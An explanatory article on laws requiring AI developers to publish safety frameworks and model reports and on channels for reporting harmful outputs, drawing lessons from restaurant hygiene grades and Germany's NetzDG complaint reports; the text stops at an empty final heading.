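# Public disclosure of AI safety measures and user reporting of harmful outputs

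## Which companies must disclose what, and to whom

In AI safety disclosure, companies that build artificial intelligence publish how they test their systems, which dangers they look for and what they do to limit them. In user reporting, people tell a company about harmful answers they have received from its AI service. In the first years of chatbots, companies largely decided for themselves how to handle both. Laws in the European Union and three American states now require parts of this work. The most influential, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026. These laws apply to different companies, and some use the same name for quite different documents, so this section distinguishes the documents before describing the laws.

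### Four kinds of disclosure

A *safety framework* is a published document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. It covers the company's overall practice rather than any one product. For example, OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in 2023, before any law required it to. California's statute uses the term "frontier AI framework".

A *model report* accompanies the release of a particular model and describes that model's uses, limits, tests and safeguards. The system cards Anthropic publishes with new versions of Claude are model reports. SB 53 calls this document a "transparency report", which is confusing because social media companies and EU law use the same phrase for something else.

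"Transparency report" can also mean figures on how many complaints a company received, how much content it removed and how many decisions it reversed over six months or a year. Meta publishes such figures for Facebook under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. "Platform transparency report" is a safer name because it distinguishes these figures from the Californian document.

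A *confidential report to a government* goes to an agency, which mostly keeps it from the public. Under SB 53, for example, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its own models, by default every three months. Developers also report critical safety incidents to the same office, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. The statute, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), exempts both kinds of report from the state's public records act, so a journalist cannot obtain them by request. Starting in 2027, the public gets an anonymized annual summary of the incidents.

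A company can do well on one of these and have nothing to show on another. For example, a developer with a thorough framework and long model reports may publish no complaint figures without breaking any of the three state laws.

### User reports, vulnerability reports and employee disclosures

Companies also receive different kinds of messages about harm from AI, and a company that sends them all to one inbox will handle some of them badly. A *user report* concerns an output. For example, a parent might report a chatbot's advice to a child about extreme dieting. The parent needs no technical knowledge and may be mistaken about whether the answer broke any rule, so the company has to review the answer and decide.

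A researcher's *vulnerability report* describes a weakness that others can exploit again, such as wording that reliably gets a model past its refusal to give weapons instructions. The method is more valuable to report than any single bad answer. Researchers commonly delay publication until the company has had time to fix the flaw, because publishing early would reveal the method to everyone else.

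An *employee disclosure* concerns the company's conduct. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the state, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal process that sends the employee monthly updates. California has similar protections and lets successful whistleblowers recover attorneys' fees, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). CSIS, a Washington think tank, compares nine frontier AI frameworks in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) and lists New York's act among the few without whistleblower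 provisions.

All three states also let any member of the public report a critical safety incident directly to the state. The agencies must review developers' reports, but they can choose whether to review the public's. This route is separate from user reporting, and a complaint like the parent's would almost never qualify. These laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Most user complaints involve far smaller and far more frequent harms.

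### Thresholds and dates

SB 53 defines a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must provide a basic model report and report incidents. Large frontier developers must also provide a framework, add risk summaries to the model report, and provide regular summaries on internal use.

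Only about five to eight companies are big enough to fall under the law, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The law normally doesn't cover a firm that builds a homework app on another company's model, however many children use the app. Brookings also reports a concern that companies may stay just under the fixed thresholds to avoid the duties. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027.

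| Law | Who must comply | In force | Safety framework | Model report | Periodic complaint figures | Report to a government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers above 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | 1 January 2026 | Large developers | All; large developers add risk summaries | No | Incidents: all. Internal-use risk: large developers. Confidential |
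| RAISE Act (New York) | Same thresholds; models developed, deployed or operating in the state | 1 January 2027 | Large developers | As in California | No | As in California, plus registration |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same thresholds | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Large developers, from 2028 | As in California | No | As in California, plus registration |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models; safety duties above 10^25 operations or by designation | 2 August 2025 for these models | Yes, to the regulator; public summary where necessary | Yes, on the same terms | No | Serious incidents, confidential |
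| DSA (EU) | Online services; heaviest duties from 45 million monthly EU users | 17 February 2024 in general; January 2027 for ChatGPT | No | No | Yes | Risk assessments, with a public version later |
| SB 243 (California) | Operators of companion chatbots, of any size | 1 January 2026; annual reports from 1 July 2027 | No, but a published protocol on suicide and self-harm | No | No; counts of crisis referrals | Annual, and the state publishes the data |

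The definitions in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follow those in California's SB 53 nearly word for word, according to the final text published by the New York State Senate, but the original bill differed from the California law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December 2025 with a memorandum objecting that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed amendments with the legislature, and signed them on 27 March 2026.

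New York also requires large developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. The state's Department of Financial Services opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026, and companies have until 1 January 2027 to use it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Registration gives the state a list of companies to supervise, but it isn't one of the four kinds of disclosure because it includes nothing about the safety of their models.

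Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law and the first to require a yearly audit by an independent outsider (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for registration and whistleblower duties, and 1 January 2028 for the framework and the audit. The enacted text sets no later date for model reports, internal-use summaries or incident reports, so those also fall due at the start of 2027. During 2027, a large developer must therefore summarise the risk assessments it made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, but this should matter little because California already requires the same developer to have one. Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three statutes together as a de facto national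 standard. That seems right for the framework and the model report, but registration and audits still differ from state to state.

The EU AI Act's safety duties for general-purpose models begin at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. CSIS notes that the European rules also cover societal risks such as large-scale manipulation, which the state laws leave out. Developers can use the accompanying voluntary code of practice to show that they meet the act's duties, but a company that declines to sign must still meet them another way. The code's safety chapter calls for a framework and a model report, both mainly for the Commission's AI Office. The public receives summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. For this reason, Brookings considers SB 53 the stronger law on transparency,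 even though it covers far less.

Under the DSA, a company's obligations depend on its number of users, not on computing power. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service under the DSA's strictest regime, and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes that ChatGPT had passed 120 million EU users in late 2025, above the threshold of 45 million. A dispute over whether an AI assistant is a search engine delayed the designation. The Commission responded by calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that retrieves, synthesises and presents information.

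That choice of category may matter for complaints. The DSA places its fullest complaint-handling duties on online platforms, which store what users post and show it to the public. Reddit and Roblox, designated on the same day, are online platforms, but ChatGPT was not designated as one, so its reports may contain fewer figures on complaints than theirs.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, is the only one of the six written for a particular kind of conversation. It applies to chatbots that simulate a continuing social relationship with the user. Operators must publish their protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and from July 2027 they must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These figures count the operator's own actions, so they omit users who complained and got no response. Other states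 are considering related duties. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska as states where chatbot legislation includes some form of transparency reporting.

### How promises became duties

In May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, leading AI companies made an unenforceable promise to publish safety frameworks; CSIS counts 20 signatories. That same year California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that went further, imposing duties on suppliers of computing power and requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned an expert report, whose final version, published in June 2025, emphasized transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report may have given Wiener the go-ahead to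 rewrite SB 53 along the same lines. A duty to hire outside evaluators was added to the bill in July 2025 and removed before passage, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. By then the text was close to what the larger companies said they were already doing, and Anthropic endorsed it. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged the voluntary frameworks but added that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". CSIS concludes that bills which mirror industry practice become law while heavier ones fail. Under SB 53, a large developer that publishes a framework must now follow it, whereas before it could drop the promise without breaking any law. A critic could fairly say that such laws otherwise require little that is new.

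### Federal law in December 2026

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" (quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). There is still no such framework, and in 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it. In December 2025, an executive order from President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. The White House then recommended in March 2026 that Congress pass a light national law that would override state laws. These moves put pressure on the states, but they do not release any company from its duties, because an executive order does not by itself displace a state statute.

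After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, the White House considered having the government review the most capable systems before release. The order it issued in June made participation voluntary, as CSIS reports.

When Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July, he said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, the Daily Herald reported. The think tank AEI is generally wary of regulation, but in October its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still treated the three states' laws as the rules that govern frontier models and called mandated transparency the right starting point. In mid-November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act. A company preparing for January 2027 therefore has to plan around state law.

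California and New York may designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is equivalent to or stricter than their own, and accept compliance with it in place of their own incident rules. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. The voluntary arrangement of June 2026 falls far short of that condition.

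## What a disclosure or a reporting channel is supposed to change

The state laws list what a company must publish, but they don't specify who should read it or what those readers should then do. Anyone who designs or judges a disclosure duty has to settle this first, because a company can meet every legal requirement with a safety framework that changes nobody's behavior. It helps to name who will act differently because of the document, and what they will do. For example, parents might choose a different homework app, or the attorney general might sue sooner. Saying that the public will be better informed is not enough, because it doesn't name an action.

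### The chain from publication to change

The best-known theory of how disclosure duties work comes from *Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil. It describes targeted transparency, in which a government makes organizations publish comparable facts about their products or practices, in the hope that other people's reactions will push those organizations toward a policy goal. The process has four steps. A company publishes information, a reader understands it, the reader acts on it, and the company notices and changes. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) had earlier divided the same process into six steps, separating what readers and companies perceive from what they do.

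Disclosure has an effect only if the information fits the habits of both the readers and the companies disclosing it. Fung and colleagues argue that readers use information when it helps them with something they already want, reaches them when and where they make a decision, and makes sense to them. Companies respond when readers' reactions affect something managers care about, such as sales or reputation, and managers can tell what caused those reactions. Labels on hazardous substances in American workplaces had little impact, partly because workers had few other job options and little power to change their working conditions.

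A disclosure can also change behavior without achieving its purpose. Congress required nutrition labels in 1990 to reduce heart disease, cancer and other chronic illnesses. If shoppers use the labels to pick cookies that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels have effects, in Fung and colleagues' terms, but are not effective.

### Five readers of an AI disclosure

Ordinary chatbot users are poorly placed to act on a developer's disclosures. The developer publishes a model report when it releases the model, but the user decides whether to trust an answer during a conversation, perhaps months later. Few users could interpret a test of whether a model helps with virus design, and the result wouldn't tell them whether to follow its medical advice. Some can't choose their service because a school or employer chose it for them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani,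 Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report commissioned by Governor Newsom, points out that others may not know which model they are using, or that they are using one at all. Even if a user cancels because of something in a model report, the company sees only a lost subscription and may blame the price.

A business customer, such as a homework app's maker choosing a model to build on, is better placed to act on a disclosure. It has staff who can read a model report, it chooses at a definite time, and it can tell the developer its reasons during the sale. But it is likely to have trouble comparing models. None of the three state laws sets a common test or score, so two developers can report different tests of the same danger, leaving the buyer unable to rank them. The buyer also has limited reason to care about catastrophic risk, because the harm would fall mostly on people who aren't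 its customers, whereas a diner who avoids a dirty restaurant protects himself. The app maker may read both reports closely and then pick the model that makes fewer arithmetic mistakes, without reducing the catastrophic risk.

Researchers understand the documents best, and they can repeat a test, find a gap or publish a comparison. Bommasani and colleagues' 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, scored 14 major developers on what they disclosed. The average score was 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for the models' impact once in use. But researchers often lack the model access or test questions they need to check a published result, and they can't cancel a large contract or fine anyone. The company may ignore their findings until a journalist, customer or official takes them up.

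Investors have more influence over managers, and a motive to look for hidden liabilities, which can be large. American tobacco companies' 1998 settlement with state attorneys general required payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. But an investor who learns from a disclosure that one developer pays for expensive safety tests that its rival skips may prefer to invest in the rival. Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* that financial reporting probably reduces fraud because accountants certify the figures and people can sue over lies. No state will require comparable certification of a safety framework until the Illinois audit duty begins in 2028.

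Disclosure works most directly through regulators, who can act against a company themselves instead of hoping that its managers notice lost customers. Bommasani and colleagues list three uses that governments have for disclosures: checking AI products before buying them, deciding whether developers' practices call for further rules, and directing scarce enforcement staff to the worst conduct. But regulators are limited by their legal powers. Under SB 53, California can act against a large developer that breaks its own framework, but it has much less power over one that faithfully follows a weak framework, and changing that would take new legislation.

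### What restaurant grades showed

The best-known evidence that the whole chain can work comes from restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants display a standard card in their windows with the grade from their latest hygiene inspection, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the result.

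*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) used inspection results, restaurants' quarterly revenue and hospital admissions to study restaurant hygiene grade cards. It found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score, but afterwards an A brought in 5% more than a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. This last finding mattered most because inspectors might have started grading more generously, but a fall in illness indicates that the kitchens were cleaner.

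Many things besides grades affect how many people go to hospital, so the study used two comparisons. It set Los Angeles against the rest of California, and foodborne illness against other digestive disorders, which cleaner kitchens should not affect. In outline, the calculation was:

Effect of grades = (change in foodborne admissions in Los Angeles − change in the rest of California) − (the same difference for other digestive disorders)

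Fung, Graham and colleagues (2007) opened *What Makes Transparency Work?*, a chapter of *Full Disclosure*, with the Los Angeles grades and called the fall in admissions "a clear sign of effectiveness".

The Los Angeles finding did not hold over a longer period. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) had planned to use hospital admissions to test a grading system in the Seattle area, but admissions fluctuated so much that even a 20% fall would have been hard to detect in a trial. To find out why Los Angeles looked so different, they extended the hospital data from five years to cover 1983 to 2009 and added the illness reports that doctors and laboratories must file.

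The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began. The main cause appears to have been contamination at a single large egg ranch. By 1998 cases were falling across the region. In Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, the salmonella rate fell by 41% that year, compared with about 20% in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues then ran the original model on the other Southern California counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998, and found "effects" about as large as in Los Angeles. The model had also assumed that foodborne and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When they dropped that assumption and compared Los Angeles with its neighbors, the effect disappeared.

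Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply under the same title. They wrote that admissions in Los Angeles fell relative to the rest of the state, and that the difference was pronounced in comparison with central and northern California. But they too found no significant difference from the rest of Southern California, which is the relevant comparison if a regional outbreak explains the fall.

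Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still evidence that diners and restaurants responded to the cards, but there is no longer good evidence that fewer people fell ill. This also weakens the finding on scores, since the hospital figures were the reason for ruling out generous grading. Published safety tests of AI models have the same problem, and it is worse because the developer often runs the test itself. A new model that scores better than the last one may be safer, or the developer may have fitted it more closely to the test.

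Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grading after the 2003 study, and the fall in illness came up in 61% of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified. A legislature that wants to know whether an AI disclosure law works should choose the outcome it will measure and collect several years of data on it before the law takes effect, which is less than a month away in New York and Illinois.

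### The case against mandated disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider reviewed research on consumer loans, medical consent, contract terms and other fields, and concluded that mandated disclosure "chronically fails to accomplish its purpose". For disclosure to work, lawmakers must pick the right facts, companies must present them clearly, and readers must find, understand and use them. A failure at any step can defeat the whole effort. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also doubt that people want to make all the decisions that disclosure is meant to inform. *TMI?* (Bubb, 2015), a review of their later book, repeats their example of a study in which half of patients wanted the doctor to choose the treatment.

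Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) that simpler documents would not solve the problem. They describe a mortgage form that did well in experiments after a federal agency redesigned it. But a borrower signing a real mortgage receives at least 50 forms, so even a good one is easily overlooked. Every new disclosure competes for attention with all the others, which they call the accumulation problem. They would repeal useless mandates even with nothing to replace them, partly because such laws give lawmakers an easy way to avoid harder choices. The passage of SB 53 after the veto of the heavier SB 1047 lends that last point some support.

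The argument against mandated disclosure gives good reason to doubt that chatbot users will study safety frameworks. But *Response to Disclosurites*, in The Regulatory Review, limits the objection to laws that make one party to a transaction inform the other. The objection does not cover companies reporting facts to a government that can act on them, so it does not apply to SB 53's confidential reports to the state.

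Experts can also interpret disclosures for the public. From 1986 Congress required American factories to report their toxic pollution. Regulators published the totals in pounds of each chemical, with little information to help residents judge the danger. In 1998 Bill Pease, a community organizer trained in toxicology, and two colleagues launched Scorecard, a website that turned the figures into maps and rankings and added information on health risks. *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, another chapter of *Full Disclosure*, presents Scorecard as a model of what intermediaries can do with official data.

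Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that intermediaries can help but say they don't need disclosure mandates to do so. That may be true for products such as toasters, which a reviewer can buy and test. But Scorecard could not have measured emissions at tens of thousands of factories, and outsiders can rarely learn how a developer tested an unreleased model unless the developer tells them. Gaps and errors in disclosures do carry over into intermediaries' work. In the pollution program's early years, congressional investigators suggested that more than a third of the factories covered had failed to report. Standard, machine-readable formats would at least make disclosures easier to compare, an idea that The New Republic's *Show Me the Money* describes in consumer finance as "smart disclosure".

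A company may change its behavior even when no outsider reacts. Ginger Jin, co-author of the restaurant study, replied to Ben-Shahar and Schneider in The Regulatory Review with the example of American water utilities. After a law made them disclose contaminant levels, large utilities reduced their violations by 30% to 44%, although customers could not easily switch suppliers. Managers may fear embarrassment, or they may discover a problem only because the law makes them measure it. Richard Craswell calls this "dynamic" disclosure, which pushes sellers to improve their products, while "static" disclosure helps buyers choose among products already on sale. A safety framework is mainly dynamic disclosure, so a regulator would learn more by asking what the developer changed while writing it than by counting its readers.

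Companies can also improve the figures they report without reducing harm. Fung and colleagues note that after the pollution law, some manufacturers may have switched to unlisted and perhaps more toxic chemicals, and others merely changed how they estimated their releases. Bubb concludes that lawmakers should judge each disclosure requirement on evidence of its results, without a general presumption for or against disclosure. That seems right for AI. Ben-Shahar and Schneider give good reasons to expect little from users, but those reasons apply much less to regulators, researchers and the developer's own staff.

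### Disclosure as evidence for later rules

In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues give a reason for disclosure that does not depend on consumers. They start from the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report on AI safety. A government that acts on limited evidence may impose measures that prove useless, while one that waits for stronger evidence may act too late. Requiring developers to publish what they know helps with both problems, because it is less burdensome than a strict rule and produces facts that show whether one is necessary.

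Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify". Policymakers should draw on developers' expertise, since developers know their own models best, but independent people must be able to check their claims. Two historical examples support the need for independent checks. Tobacco companies' internal research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies publicly stressed doubt. The first federal disclosure rule, in 1966, required only a single line on each pack warning that smoking "may be hazardous", and it did not bring out the companies' evidence. ExxonMobil's researchers modeled global warming fairly accurately while the company described such projections as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues do not suggest that AI developers share those companies' motives, but they conclude that transparency is only a means to accountability and often needs outside checks, including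 third-party evaluation and protection for whistleblowers.

California's SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. It protects whistleblowers but requires no outside evaluation. This approach also doesn't specify what evidence would justify stricter rules. Without such a standard, a legislature can keep collecting evidence indefinitely, and companies that want to avoid regulation can keep asking for more study, as the tobacco industry did. A regulator could commit itself in advance, for example by promising to seek mandatory audits if it finds two developers that did not run the tests described in their frameworks.

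### Four aims of a reporting channel

User reports carry information from the public to the company, and they can strengthen the last link of the chain. A person who complains can give a reason, whereas managers have to guess why someone cancelled a subscription. One design principle of the Transparency Policy Project, Fung, Graham and Weil's research group, is to help disclosers understand why users' choices changed. A reporting channel can do more than this, and its designers need to distinguish four aims.

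*Redress* means putting things right for the person who reported the output, for example by stopping a model from repeating a false accusation about her. *Repair* means changing the system so that other people do not receive the same kind of output. To do this, engineers need enough detail to reproduce the fault. A company can do one without the other. It might pay a refund but leave the system unchanged, so that the next user gets the same answer, or it might fix the model without telling the person who complained.

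*Early warning* means noticing a new danger from scattered reports before anyone has confirmed it. In late 2002 and early 2003, health workers and villagers in Guangdong, China, sent messages about a mysterious respiratory illness, and private disease trackers picked them up. The Chinese government denied the outbreak, and the World Health Organization's rules let it respond only to government alerts. By the time it issued a global alert in March 2003, travelers had caught SARS, which went on to kill 774 people. According to *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, acting on the early messages might have averted the pandemic. The organization's members later changed the rules so that it could respond to reports from citizens. An AI company that looks for patterns only among upheld reports would make the same mistake of waiting for confirmation.

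A *record that others can check* shows outsiders what people reported and what the company did about it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend reporting systems for adverse events partly because they would show governments what harm models do after release and where existing agencies lack the authority to respond. Such a record is useful only if the company keeps its categories stable from year to year and keeps decisions that later prove embarrassing in the record.

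These aims can conflict. Suppose the parent who reports that a chatbot gave a child dieting advice also asks the company to delete the conversation. For redress, the company should delete it quickly. For repair, engineers need the whole exchange, including what the child said about her health, because earlier messages may have led the model to its answer. For early warning, staff should count the report the day it arrives, along with any others about dieting, before a reviewer has decided whether the parent is right. An outside auditor might want to read the original conversation a year later to judge whether that decision was fair.

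The company could ask the parent for permission to keep a copy without the child's name. If the parent refuses, it could delete the text and keep only the date, the model version, the type of harm and its decision. The family would get what it asked for, and the complaint would still help the company spot patterns of harm. But engineers might never reproduce the fault, and the auditor could confirm that the company had received a complaint but not whether it had handled the complaint correctly. The company has to decide which of these losses to accept before the first report arrives, because it can't recover a deleted conversation.

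## What platform transparency reports achieved and where they failed

Social media companies have had to publish figures on user complaints since 2018, years before any law made AI developers publish safety frameworks. Their transparency reports are the best available evidence of what happens when a company counts complaints about its own service. In one clear case, a law's reporting requirements were sensible but the resulting figures were useless.

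### Germany's hidden complaint form

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, known as the NetzDG, took full effect on 1 January 2018. It listed 22 existing crimes, such as incitement to hatred and defamation, and required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. Networks generally had seven days for less obvious cases. Any large network that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish a report every six months on how many complaints it received, what they alleged, how many led to removal and how long removal took. Lawmakers wanted the reports to inform the public and provide evidence of whether the law worked.

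The first reports differed enormously, as Heldt found in *Reading between the lines and the numbers* (2019).

| Network | Complaints, January to June 2018 | Complaints, July to December 2018 | Staff handling them in mid-2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 264,818 | 256,462 | More than 50 |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 250,957 | About 100 |
| Facebook | 886 | 500 | About 65 |

Facebook had more users than Twitter or YouTube, yet Twitter counted about 300 times as many complaints as Facebook. In half a year, Facebook received about 14 reports per reviewer, while YouTube received more than 2,000.

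Most of the difference probably came from where each company put its complaint form. YouTube and Twitter added a NetzDG option to their existing menus for flagging posts. Facebook's menu offered only categories from its own rules, such as nudity or hate speech, so users had to find a separate link beside the page with the company's legal details to make a legal complaint. According to Facebook's *NetzDG Transparency Report* (2018), the form then asked for full contact information, the section of the criminal code that the post violated, an explanation of why it was illegal and an electronic signature. Heldt adds that the form warned users that false statements could be punishable, although that rule did not apply to statements made to a private company. Someone who saw a threatening post would naturally use the ordinary flagging menu, and Facebook did not count those complaints in its NetzDG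 figures.

Even Facebook's small total depended on what was counted. One report could name several posts and several crimes, so the 886 reports covered 1,704 posts and contained 2,461 allegations of particular crimes. Facebook removed or blocked content after 218 reports (25%), but this amounted to only 362 posts (21%). The company explained these distinctions, but later accounts omitted them. Peukert (2022), in *Das Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz*, gives 1,704, the number of posts, as the number of complaints for the same six months.

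### The €2 million fine and what followed

Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million on 2 July 2019 over its compulsory report on complaints about illegal content. The office argued that Facebook's complaint count was unrealistically small compared with those of other large networks, according to Taylor Wessing's *Enforcing the German Network Enforcement Act*. It concluded that Facebook had listed only a fraction of the complaints because many users had sent theirs through the ordinary flagging menu, according to Drabiniok's *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook* (2019). As further evidence that the report was incomplete, the office cited discrepancies with the Community Standards Enforcement Report, in which Facebook voluntarily published figures on the enforcement of its own rules.

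According to *Germany fines Facebook $2.3 million under hate speech law* (2019), the office also found that Facebook had given incomplete information about its reviewers' language skills and had not made clear whether it told complainants the reasons for its decisions.

Facebook disputed the finding and argued, reasonably, that the law was unclear. The law required a complaint procedure that was "easily recognisable" and "directly accessible", but it did not require networks to build that procedure into their existing menus. On 19 July, Facebook announced that it would appeal "to get the clarity we need", but also said that it intended to drop the appeal, the Associated Press (2019) reported. According to Peukert, the case was still pending in October 2021, more than two years after the fine, so there was still no final ruling on which complaints a network had to count.

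Facebook's NetzDG figure rose from 1,050 in the first half of 2019 to 4,274 in the second half, after the fine. These later numbers appear to count posts rather than reports. The increase suggests the pressure had some effect, but the total was still tiny for a network of Facebook's size.

Before the courts had settled the dispute, a 2020 bill in the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, aimed to make the reports more informative and easier to compare. According to the bill, the Federal Office of Justice could not yet order a company to correct defects. The office could fine Facebook for a bad report but could not make it move its complaint form. AI regulators need both powers, because a fine imposed a year later does not recover the complaints that people never managed to send.

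By the end of June 2020 the office had opened 1,462 proceedings under the NetzDG, 1,353 of them after users complained that a network had not removed something. Peukert reports that the Facebook fine was the only one the office had imposed, and that it was for problems with the complaint form and the report, not for failing to remove posts. An incomplete report was easier to prove because the office could compare published documents, whereas to prove bad moderation it had to find a pattern of illegal posts left online.

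In a later case, the office fined the messaging service Telegram €5.125 million in October 2022, partly for having no way to report illegal content. A court in Bonn overturned the fines because the office had named the wrong Telegram company, according to heise online's *Wrong recipient*, although the office could still appeal. New York's registration rule for large AI developers should help the state avoid naming the wrong company.

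### How the choice of what to count changed the verdict on the law

The NetzDG reports showed that on average only 28% of complaints led to removal, and Germany's official evaluation in 2020 found no sign of systematic over-removal. These findings seemed to answer critics who had feared that networks would delete legal posts to avoid fines.

But that evaluation drew on reports about NetzDG complaints. All three networks first checked a reported post against their own rules, and turned to German criminal law only if the post passed. The figures also excluded any posts they removed without a NetzDG complaint. In *Stand des Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetzes und Digital Services Acts* (2022), the German government acknowledged that studies which also counted removals under company rules had found signs of over-removal. It had not done any further monitoring itself.

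The narrow definition of a complaint affected Facebook's reputation and also limited what lawmakers could learn about the risk that most concerned the law's opponents. An AI company could create the same gap by publishing figures on complaints about illegal outputs but omitting the much larger number of answers it blocks under its own usage policy.

Outsiders also tested the platforms. When the German government proposed the NetzDG, it cited monitoring in which YouTube deleted 90% of the illegal content examined, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. These rates measured how the companies responded, which a count of incoming complaints cannot do. Testing continued under the law. *Überwachung der Beschwerdeverfahren sozialer Netzwerke nach §3 Netz-DG* (2021) covers a third cycle, from the first half of 2020, that checked the networks' complaint routes. A regulator that suspects a complaint form is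 hard to find can learn a lot by asking ten people to look for it.

### The DSA's reports and public database

The DSA largely replaced the NetzDG in February 2024. HateAid's *Mixed feelings* (2024), a statement by a German group that supports victims of online abuse, welcomed the new protection for people in countries without such a law but warned of setbacks for German users. Reporting duties have fared worse in the United States, where a federal appeals court blocked parts of California's platform reporting law in 2024 on free speech grounds.

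Under the DSA, most online services publish a report once a year, and very large platforms publish one every six months. They state how many notices about illegal content they received, what action they took and the median time they took to act. They also describe their automated moderation, including indicators of its error rate, and state how many users challenged a decision and how many decisions they reversed. The number of reversals is especially useful because it is one of the few figures in the report that concern the company's mistakes.

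The largest platforms published their first reports in autumn 2023, and each company chose its own format. The European Commission adopted a common template in November 2024. Companies had to start collecting data for it on 1 July 2025, and the first reports using it were due in early 2026. The template fixes the categories, reporting periods and file format, so researchers no longer have to copy numbers out of differently organized PDFs.

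Two companies can fill in the same template correctly and still produce numbers that mean different things, because a template can't correct for differences in how easily people can complain. In October 2025, seven years after Facebook's first NetzDG report, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made users go through unnecessary steps to report illegal content.

The DSA's more original contribution is a public database of individual decisions, which the Commission opened in September 2023. When a platform removes or restricts a post, it must send the user a statement of reasons and submit a copy, without personal data, to the database. Each entry records the restriction, the type of violation, and the dates of the post and the decision. It also records whether the platform relied on the law or on its own rules, and whether it used automation to find the post or decide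 what to do about it.

Entries in the database do not include the post, so a researcher can count how often a platform removed something as hate speech but can't check whether any of it was hateful. The database also leaves out complaints that led to no restriction, even if the platform was wrong to reject them. An AI database built the same way would record the answers a company agreed were harmful but omit any complaint it wrongly dismissed.

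### What researchers found in the database

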